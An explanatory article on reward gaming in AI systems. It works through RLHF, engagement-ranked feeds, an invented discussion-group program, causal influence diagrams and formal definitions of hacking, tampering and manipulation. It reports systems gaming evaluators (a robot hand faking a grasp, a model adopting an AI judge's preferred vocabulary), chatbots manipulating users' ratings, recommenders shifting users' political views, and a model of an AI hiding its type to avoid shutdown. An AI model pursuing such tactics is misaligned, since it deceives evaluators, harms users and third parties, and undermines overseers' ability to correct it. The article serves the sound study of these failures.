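# Reward gaming through effects on evaluators and third parties

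## Scores, evaluators and the people around them

Reward gaming occurs when a machine-learning system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Most AI systems learn, at least in part, by increasing a numerical score, such as the points in a game, a person's rating or the clicks on a post. The designers want the score to measure an intended quality, such as the correctness of an answer or the worth of a conversation. The technical literature calls the score the observed reward and the intended quality the intended reward.

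Many well-known cases of reward gaming come from games and simulations, where a program exploits a glitch to collect points without doing the intended task. When people give the score, a system may raise it by influencing those people or what others do in front of them, since flattery, anger and false reports all affect human judgement.

### Where a score comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The rules of a video game can supply the reward, but no such rules exist for a helpful answer or a graceful movement. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used a human overseer instead. The overseer compared pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. The program had to learn to produce behaviour the overseer would prefer,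 with as few comparisons as possible.

People don't have time to judge every attempt a program makes in training, so developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to human choices and use it to score the attempts. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a numerical reward. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards until these percentages match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every response would not change any prediction.

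Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model rates them, and the training algorithm reinforces or discourages each one based on its rating. Because the rating applies to the whole response, it doesn't identify which feature made one answer better than another.

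Developers can also train on the reactions of ordinary users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this feedback costs the company nothing, that pleased users come back, and that individual ratings let a model adapt to individual tastes. Companies mix such ratings with other signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rates responses on criteria including correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight of each shapes the resulting model. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By OpenAI's early account, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

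Social media feeds work similarly. A platform may care about revenue, or about whether users are still content a year from now, but neither goal helps it decide which post to show someone in the next second. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), explains that platforms therefore rank by engagement, meaning users' observable moment-to-moment behavior, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. A model predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of these ways, and the platform combines the predictions in a weighted sum.

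Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster*, analyse the formula that X, formerly Twitter, published in March 2023. It multiplied the predicted probability of a reply by 13.5, of a repost by 1.0 and of a like by 0.5, then added the results. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it, those two reactions contribute 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32 to its score. A post with a 4% chance of each gets 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56 and ranks higher, though the user is less likely to like it. The probabilities are forecasts, but weighting a reply at 27 times a like is the company's judgement, which it can revise. X kept the weighted sum when it published a new version in January 2026, and the weights it released that August cut the reply to 5.0.

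Training is only one way to raise a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes changing a model's internal weights from two lighter methods: drawing many outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, and rewriting the standing instructions in the model's prompt until scores improve. Any of these can exploit a weak score without the system understanding the weakness, because selecting for high-scoring outputs is enough.

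### A discussion group

The example used from here on is an invented program that picks one question a day for an online discussion group. The group's organiser runs the program and wants good discussions. Every evening, the members who visited rate the day, and the program favours the kind of question that has led to the best ratings.

Questions are either careful or baiting. A careful question has quality 7, and the onlookers rate the day 7. A baiting question has quality 4, but it starts a quarrel between two members. The quarrel entertains the onlookers and adds 5 points to their rating, so the day scores 9. The two members each lose 3 points of welfare, but they do not rate the day.

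| | Intended quality | Added by the quarrel | Score | Total loss of the two who quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful question | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Baiting question | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

An optimiser picks the baiting question because it scores 9 and the other question scores 7. It can learn this by asking both kinds for a few weeks and comparing the average scores, without any theory of human nature.

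Even if the onlookers' fun counts in full, and a point of rating is assumed to equal a point of welfare, the baiting question comes to 9 − 6 = 3, well short of 7. The score has two separate faults. It was a poor measure of what the organiser wanted, which was good discussions, and the organiser got worse ones. It also did not include the harm to the two people whose quarrel entertained the onlookers. If the organiser had only wanted to amuse the onlookers, the first fault would disappear, but the two who quarrelled would be no better off.

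In this story, the organiser is the user and the onlookers are the evaluators. An evaluator is any person, group or other model whose judgement or behaviour produces the score. The two who quarrel are third parties, people affected by the system who are neither its users nor its evaluators. The roles differ in other settings. A person who chats with a bot and presses thumbs-up is both user and evaluator, while in classic RLHF the evaluators are paid raters who may never use the product.

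### Ways to a higher score

The program could raise its score by doing better work. A question of quality 8 would earn an 8, and everyone would be satisfied.

The system could also influence its evaluators, for example by opening each day with a compliment to the group's loyal readers. Feedback gaming means getting an evaluator to give a higher score without a matching gain in intended quality, and it does not take a sophisticated system. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand, from the 2017 work on human preferences, that was meant to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging. Evaluators that are models have their own weaknesses. Wahi reports a case in which a prompt change made a system adopt the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The judge's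 pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

A system can change what its evaluators want as well as mislead them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that aims to satisfy its users' preferences. It can earn a high reward by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. The researchers class the nudge as reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the score rather than exploiting a flaw in it.

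The baiting question raises the rating in a third way, by changing how two other people behave where the onlookers can see it. It does so without telling the onlookers anything false or flattering them. The same approach can work on feeds, since a comment raises a post's rank whatever the commenter's mood, and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls divisive content a reliable way to get comments.

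The score alone cannot distinguish these cases, because a superb question and a quarrel can both lead to a 9. Researchers therefore draw causal diagrams of how an action affects a score.

### What pressure does to the gap

Any score built on human judgement will be wrong somewhere. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model as an estimate, made from a limited set of comparisons, that training then treats as the goal. The comparisons also have faults, and Williams and colleagues list several: people reward answers that agree with them, rate before the consequences of advice have shown, and cannot see everything a chatbot did on their behalf, and a few give misleading ratings on purpose. Engagement has a further problem, because people react to things they do not want more of. The Knight First Amendment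 Institute's *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts the platform's ranking picked for them.

An error in the score can be harmless, though. The gap between score and intended quality is 0 for the careful question and 5 for the baiting one. If the onlookers instead added 5 to every day's score, the careful question would score 12 against 9 and the program would choose it. Wahi makes the general point that a score that is off by a constant still ranks every option correctly, so no amount of optimisation against it does harm. Errors do harm only when they favour some actions over others and the system can find those actions.

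Optimisation can raise a score through better work or through errors in the scoring. Early in training, score and quality often rise together because a poor model has plenty of room to improve. Later, the easy improvements run out but the scoring errors remain. When researchers train against a reward model and check the results with a separate "gold" model that stands in for true preference, the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score first rises and then falls. This is called over-optimisation. Wahi cautions that quality may also rise throughout or fall from the start, depending on where the errors lie.

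Better learning algorithms can make reward gaming worse. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A less capable learner might not have found this solution and might have done something closer to what the designers wanted, so designers have to specify the task more exactly as the learner improves.

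Developers usually respond by limiting how far training changes the model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says that optimisation against it needs regularisation, in practice often a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This penalty helps when the errors lie far from the model's initial behaviour, but much less when an exploit is close to what the model already does. The discussion program's stock of questions included baiting ones from the start, so it only had to ask them more often.

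### Where the worry came from

Economists had long known a version of the problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought it to machine learning as part of a set of practical research problems. Two of these start from a badly chosen objective, and the paper illustrates both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In "reward hacking", the robot satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might shut its eyes, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. In "negative side effects", the robot knocks over a vase while cleaning because its objective doesn't cover vases.

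In discussing reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues warned that a system with a human in its reward loop has an incentive to coerce or harm that human. On side effects, they wrote that the real concern is harm to other people's interests, and that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. They argued that such failures are more than the mistakes of careless designers and deserve general study, because partially observed goals and correlations that break down under optimization occur in many fields.

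The baiting question does not fit neatly under either heading. The cleaning robot knocks over the vase because it can clean faster that way, but it gains nothing from the vase breaking. The discussion program does gain from the quarrel, because the quarrel raises its rating. Only the resulting hurt is a by-product, meaning an effect that does not itself raise the score.

Three years later the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the idea to social media in his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not to show users what they like, as most people assume. It is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he linked the effects of such algorithms to the resurgence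 of fascism.

Even some readers who shared the general worry doubted the claim. The 2021 post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, quoted the passage and asked for evidence. It accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but thought this unlikely of the algorithms then in use. It argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so would probably be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. A reply added that extreme political posts draw clicks straight away, so training would probably favour them even if they changed nobody's mind. A feed full of such posts is therefore weak evidence that its algorithm has learned to change the people who read it.

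## The routes from an action to a score

The argument over Russell's claim confused whether a particular recommender has learned to change its users with whether changing them could raise its score at all. Answering the first question requires data, while the second depends on what affects what, which researchers work out by drawing a causal influence diagram.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for something that can vary, and its shape shows its role. A square is a decision node, a choice the system makes. A diamond is a utility node, the quantity the system maximises, which here means the score. A circle is a chance node, which stands for anything else, such as the weather or a reader's mood. A solid arrow from A to B means A can affect B. A dotted arrow from A into a square means the system has the value of A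 when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a diamond.

Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to predict how a system will behave if training pushes it to maximise the utility, which the diagram shows as a diamond.

The diagram of the discussion group has one square, the question the program picks tonight, and one diamond, the onlookers' rating. A dotted arrow runs into the square from past ratings, which the program has seen. Three routes lead from the square to the diamond:

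- On the quality path, the question affects how good the discussion is, and a good discussion earns a good rating.
- On the evaluator path, the program adds something that pleases the onlookers, such as a compliment, and pleased onlookers rate generously.
- On the quarrel path, the question sets two members against each other, and the quarrel amuses the onlookers.

All the routes end with the onlookers, because they do the rating, but only the evaluator path affects them directly without changing the discussion. Another arrow runs from the quarrel to the hurt it causes the two members, but it does not lead to the rating because those two do not rate the day. An arrow also runs from the weather to the rating, since rain may put people in a generous mood, but the choice of question does not affect the weather.

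### Control incentives

A system has a control incentive over a variable when influencing that variable is a way to raise its score. Everitt and Carey's group define this precisely with a thought experiment. Suppose the system takes an action that is best for its score, and call that score U. Now suppose it takes the same action, but one variable X has the value it would have had under some other action d, and this change carries through to the score. Call the new score U(X under d). The system has a control incentive over X if the expected values of U and U(X under d) differ for every policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the score.

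The discussion program gets its highest score, 9, by asking the baiting question. The table keeps that question and changes one variable at a time to the value it would have under the careful question.

| Variable changed | New score | Control incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (7 in place of 4) | 12 | Yes |
| Quarrel (none) | 4 | Yes |
| Hurt to the two members (0 in place of 6) | 9 | No |
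| Weather (the same under either question) | 9 | No |

Neither question flatters anyone, so the evaluator path makes no difference here. It would matter as soon as the program could add a compliment.

The program has a control incentive over the quality of the discussion even though it chose the worse discussion, and the organiser wants it to have that incentive. So a control incentive is not a fault in itself. A system can also have a control incentive without acting on it. If the quarrel added only 2 points, the baiting question would score 6 and the program would pick the careful one, which scores 7, because the loss of quality would outweigh the points from the quarrel. The program would still have a control incentive over the quarrel, because a careful question that also came with a quarrel would score 9.

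The weather row reflects a correction in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), which points out that an earlier definition overstated the incentives behind an agent's behaviour because it included events the agent cannot bring about. The program would benefit from rain but cannot cause it, so the benefit does not affect which question the program asks.

Doing this arithmetic for a real system requires knowing the numbers, so Everitt and colleagues proved a criterion based only on the arrows. A control incentive over X is possible if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through X to the score. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score. They also showed that any diagram with such a path is compatible with some set of numbers that creates the incentive.

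The real numbers may differ, however. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) stresses that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one is present. If quarrels bored the onlookers and added nothing to their rating, the diagram would still show the path through the quarrel, because quarrels could affect ratings, but the incentive would be gone.

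Ruling out an incentive also requires drawing every arrow. An organiser who did not know that quarrels amuse people would leave out the arrow from the quarrel to the rating and wrongly conclude that the program had no reason to start a quarrel. Everitt and Carey's group accept that the causal relationships must be known, but say that many of them follow directly from how designers build a system and its objective.

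A feed that maximises clicks contains the worrying path, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The group suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions. This partly supports Russell's claim, since nobody can rule out the incentive. But a diagram does not show how strong incentives are relative to each other, so it does not answer the doubters on the EA Forum, who expected the gain to be tiny.

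A path from an action to the score is usually harmless if it runs only through the program's own later choice. Suppose the program polls members about topics they enjoy and uses the answers only to choose tomorrow's question. Everitt and Hutter's group explain that the only reason to influence the answers is then to make them more informative. The program gains nothing by charming the people it polls. If the answers also count towards the score, it could gain by charming them.

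### Harm as a by-product and harm as a means

In a diagram of the cleaning robot example, an arrow runs from the robot's route to the vase, but none runs from the vase to the score, so breaking the vase is a by-product. The quarrel, however, is on a path to the score, so it can be a means of raising the score.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for telling these apart. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although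 he knew that he would.

Suppose a quarrel were certain to break out even on a day when the program asked the careful question. That question would then score 7 + 5 = 12, which beats the baiting question's 9, so the program intended the quarrel. If instead the two members were certain to be hurt, but with no quarrel for the onlookers to watch, the careful question would still score 7 and lose to the baiting one, so the program did not intend the hurt.

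Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the program intends the quarrel but not the hurt, even though the group cannot have one without the other. The definition is meant to capture what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only desired outcomes. Indirect intent also covers almost certain side effects, so it would include the hurt. Whether the program intends the hurt also depends on how detailed the diagram is. If the onlookers laugh because the two are visibly wounded, an arrow runs from the hurt to the rating, and the hurt becomes a means as well.

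An action can have several purposes. Suppose the program adds a compliment worth 5 more points to its baiting question, so the day scores 14. The careful question would score only 12 if either a quarrel or a compliment were guaranteed, but 17 if both were. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to count as intended together, provided that no smaller set would be enough. This condition excludes incidental effects. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to cut her tax bill. She also ends up on the charity's newsletter list, but that was not one of her reasons for giving.

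Removing a harm shows whether it was a means to the score or a by-product. Moving the vase doesn't lower the robot's score. If the two members make peace, the baiting question's score falls from 9 to 4, and a program that keeps trying new questions will come to favour any that provoke another pair. By-products can still do great damage. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training that leaves out whatever a system gains along chosen paths, and they warn that the system may still affect the people or things on those paths by accident.

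Ward and colleagues also describe a behavioural version of their test for when nobody can inspect the agent's reasons. Observers fix an outcome and watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. One game-playing agent had trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the right, so it had not been trying to get the coin. When OpenAI's GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana", it kept hinting after the user said "apple" and stopped after the user said "banana".

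The organiser could try this by having two volunteers act out a mock quarrel every evening. If a second quarrel adds no further fun, the careful question now scores 12 against 9, and a program that was aiming for the quarrel should switch to that question once it has learned the new averages.

The test can mislead, though, because fixing an outcome in a conversation means adding words, which can affect the response in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence more likely caused the refusal by drawing attention to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

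### A comedian, a lawyer and a teacher

The test gives clear answers about vases but less clear ones about people whose work is to move an audience. For example, a comedian scored on laughter might mock a man in the front row. If the room laughs at the man's blushing, his embarrassment is a means, since a kinder joke that made him blush as much would have got as many laughs. If the room laughs at the line and nobody can see his face, his embarrassment is a by-product. Either way, the comedian is not gaming the score, because the audience came to laugh and did. The man may still have a complaint, but how serious it is depends on facts the diagram omits, such as whether he chose that seat hoping to be picked on.

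A lawyer shows the jury photographs that make them furious with the defendant. The verdict is the score and the jurors are the evaluators. The lawyer is using their anger to influence the verdict, but that alone does not settle whether the lawyer is gaming it. The photographs may be the best evidence in the case, and the anger may follow from a correct understanding of what happened. If the lawyer instead angers the jurors with the defendant's unpopular opinions, which have no bearing on the charge, their anger changes the verdict without any basis in the evidence. Most real cases probably lie between these, and it is hard to say when the anger begins to exceed what the evidence justifies.

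A teacher opens a lesson with a question that starts a shouting match, and a few students go home upset. If the argument leads students to read and learn more, it is a means to a higher score, but it raises the score by improving learning, which is the intended quality. If an inspector instead gives marks for lively lessons, the same argument raises the mark even when nobody learns anything.

Whether a system uses an effect on people as a means is therefore a separate question from whether its score has diverged from the intended quality. In the discussion group, both are true.

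### When a score can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the gap between score and quality into a formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which is the score, with a true reward, which is the intended quality. Write J_proxy(π) for the total that policy π can expect to collect under the proxy, and J_true(π) for the total under the true reward. The pair is hackable if the system could follow two policies, π and π′, such that

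J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the quality. In the discussion group, where π is the careful question and π′ is the baiting one, the score rises from 7 to 9 and the quality falls from 7 to 4.

A proxy score that leaves something out is not always hackable. In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two (1 against 0), although its true reward is lower (1 against 2). If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. Rounding can also be safe or unsafe. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and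 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1) but is worth less (2.5 against 3).

The definition depends only on whether a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never moves from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

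They then proved that if the system may follow any policy, including ones that choose at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. An example shows why random choice matters. Suppose an excellent question has score 10 and quality 10, a middling one has score 6 and quality 4, and a dull one has 0 for both. The score puts the three questions in the right order. But a program that tosses a coin between the excellent question and the dull one averages 5 on both measures. The middling question has a higher score than this average (6 against 5) but lower quality (4 against 5).

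With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned rewards may be better as training aids than as goals to optimise. They concede that their conservative definition of hackability weakens this conclusion, because a proxy can be hackable in principle and do no harm under limited optimisation.

Whether the pair is hackable also depends on what the designer includes in the true reward. If the organiser wants only to amuse the onlookers, the pair is unhackable, however much the two members suffer. It becomes hackable again if the true reward also counts their loss.

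### Gaming and tampering

In all these cases, the rule that turns a day's events into a rating has stayed fixed. Everitt and Hutter's group study agents that can interfere with that rule. They show the reward function, which is the rule itself, and the information that reaches it separately in the diagram. An agent may have a path to a higher score through either.

Reward function tampering means improperly changing the rule. In the group's example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. One switch sets the reward for rocks and another the reward for diamonds, each at +1 or −1, and at the start they wrongly favour rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the switches. The agent gets the highest score by avoiding the user, setting both switches to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. When people's feedback trains the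 reward function, an agent can also interfere with that feedback, which the group call feedback tampering.

Input tampering feeds the rule false information without changing the rule itself. The group imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They define this kind of tampering as breaking the link between the input and the facts that matter for the task. An agent that holds a picture of a diamond up to a camera breaks that link, even if the camera faithfully shows what is in front of it.

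The discussion program is gaming its reward when it asks the baiting question. The onlookers see a real quarrel and rate it as they would any other, but their ratings of quarrels were already a poor guide to quality. The program would be tampering with the reward function if it rewrote the software that averages the ratings, and with the input if it showed the onlookers a doctored transcript.

The border between gaming and tampering is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as one variety of gaming, while Skalse and colleagues treat all tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the line imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state of the world it examines includes the tampering's effects. The label also depends on which part of the world one calls the reward function, and with human evaluators, part of that function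 is in their heads. Everitt and Hutter's group suggest that if feeds stir up their users' emotions to get more likes, as some suspect, they already tamper with their reward process.

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, and the chatbots learned to manipulate users into giving ratings that did not reflect any benefit to the users. Earlier writers had called this feedback tampering. Williams and colleagues chose "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" fitted deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in someone's preferences or values, and their chatbots seemed to exploit flaws in how the users already rated. They acknowledge that either term fits the mathematics.

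A designer who finds a flaw in a score can correct it, and exploiting that flaw will no longer earn a reward. An agent that can replace its reward function can escape the correction, because its reward then comes from the new function. However, preventing tampering does not make the score a good one, and a program that cannot tamper with its ratings will still ask baiting questions if they raise its score.

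### Influencing what other people do

The diagrams so far have had a single decision-maker, but the two members who quarrel also make decisions, such as whether to reply and how angrily. A multi-agent influence diagram gives each person or system its own squares and diamonds. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) uses one to define a manipulation incentive. One path must run from the manipulator's decision through the target's decision to the manipulator's reward, and another from the manipulator's decision to the target's reward.

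The discussion program meets both conditions. Its question affects the members' replies, which raise its rating and lower the members' welfare. But the arrows would be the same if the question had drawn out a shy member who enjoyed telling a good story, because a path shows only that one thing can affect another, not whether the effect is an increase or a decrease.

In a forum post under the same title, Ward (2022) also classified incentives to influence another agent's action by their effect on that agent. Such an incentive is a manipulation incentive if the influence leaves the agent worse off, and a cooperation incentive if it leaves the agent better off. The baiting question fits the first definition and the shy member's question fits the second, though both raise the rating by changing what somebody else does.

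Both definitions rest on what Ward calls an influence incentive, which is broader than a control incentive. It applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. An agent has an influence incentive over a variable if the variable would have come out differently had the agent followed some worse policy, whichever best responses the other agents chose. Such variables include side effects as well as means to the agent's goal.

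Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, work through a case with an AI and a human overseer. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human's wishes, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The human gets 1 for keeping an aligned AI or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 for a mistake. The AI gets 1 for acting according to its type and −1 for acting against it. It also gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it is shut down.

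If the AI acted according to its type, it would reveal that type, and the human would always decide correctly. Both would average 1. If the AI always helps, the human learns nothing about its type and leaves it on, so the AI averages 10 and the human 0. The AI therefore has an influence incentive over the human's decision. Since that influence lowers the human's average score by 1, the incentive meets Ward's definition of a manipulation incentive.

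A system can manipulate someone other than its own evaluator. In a conference abstract, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) describe two teams, each of one human and one AI, that make two types of vaccine. A human with preference θ, between 0 and 1, values a batch at θ times the number of type one plus (1 − θ) times the number of type two. The humans state their preferences, and the AIs then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One AI can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's human then does best to give in and withhold truthful feedback, so that team's AI never learns what its human wants.

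The proposed remedy is to have the AIs assume that all the humans want similar things. The other human's statements are then evidence about what an AI's own human wants, and listening can be worth more than threatening. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to anyone. Making 90 of type one is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9. If the two humans lean in opposite directions but their preferences differ by at most 1/18, neither leans far enough for 90 of one type to be better. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected under the forum post that the remedy is temporary at best, because an AI that has learned all it can about the reward has no further reason to listen. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was also unsure whether to endorse the assumption.

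The definition of manipulation includes a chess player forcing an opponent into a losing move, because this influences the opponent's action and leaves the opponent worse off, though few people would call it manipulation. The definition also excludes some cases that the everyday word covers, such as a chatbot that lies to a patient for the patient's own good, which would count as cooperating. Ward planned to classify the ways one agent manipulates another, including deception, threats and exploitation.

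## Changing what people want or how they judge

Under Ward's definition, influence counts as manipulation only if it leaves a person worse off by that person's own standards. A system that interacts with someone every day may change those standards too. If the onlookers in the discussion group came to love quarrels, they would sincerely give baiting questions high ratings.

### Predicting people or making them predictable

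A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or, as Russell feared, by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. A crash predictor that learned from summer data will do badly on snowy roads, but this shift is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause the snow.

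A recommender can change who is in its audience, since inflammatory posts may drive moderate readers away. It can also change what individual readers believe, since people who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable. Not every effect on people is bad; for example, a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would pick up the behaviour no more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had, and revealed otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Causal diagrams address only whether an incentive can be present. In many recommenders, the incentive to change readers is hidden because they are trained on the next click, which doesn't capture how this week's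 posts affect readers a month later. Krueger and colleagues worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal it.

The researchers tested this in environments small enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive it could detect. In one, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to its reward now but takes a whole point off in the next round, so constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −½. The learner was set to count only the current round's reward, so it ought to defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for a better position later, as a recommender would if it gave up a few clicks to change what its users want.

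Ordinary learning algorithms passed the test, but population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better, so their copies spread, although no individual learner looked ahead. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, failed in three of five runs even without this selection, and in those runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its last one, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −½.

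The researchers then simulated a news recommender, assuming that showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic and that readers use the service less when the top article bores them. Any recommender therefore shifts its readership in this simulation, and the experiment measured how much more shift population-based training causes. Over 20 matched trials, recommenders trained this way predicted clicks more accurately, changed both the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster, and moved the interests further overall. Compared with ordinary recommenders of equal accuracy, they caused more shift only when accuracy was above about 60%, so weaker ones apparently could not exploit the opportunity to shift readers.

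Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that none benefits later from its own earlier actions. It cut failures to nearly the ordinary level in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### A recommender that plans ahead

The harm in those experiments came from selection. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a system that plans a whole sequence of recommendations. The paper's causal diagram contains the familiar path from posts through a user's interests to later clicks, but the system cannot see those interests. Two students might click the same three articles on student politics, one because she likes politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but she is more likely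 to click on an article about federal politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's interests. They distinguish this from tampering with a reward function because the rule that turns clicks into reward stays the same. The system instead changes how the user, who is part of the environment, responds.

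In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. Because studies had found that exposure to opposing views can deepen polarisation, the researchers made posts from the opposing side push users further towards their own. For left-wing users, roughly the first quarter of the posts were centrist or left-wing, which let the recommender infer their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and later returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. The recommender tampered with the preferences of every user except the centrist.

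Showing the strongly left-wing user some right-wing posts first can increase total clicks. This user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Suppose ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the 40% to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. Those ten would bring an average of 1 click and the next twenty left-wing posts 15, for a total of 16.

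The result shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect if it exists. It is not evidence that real users respond this way, which only field studies can establish. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) went further by deliberately rewarding simulated recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs, but cautioned that the work was not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening or even possible with current methods.

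### Bob and the conspiracy feed

These studies treat the change in the user as a fault. But people also change for good reasons, and a designer then has to decide whether the person's judgement before or after the change should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for this question.

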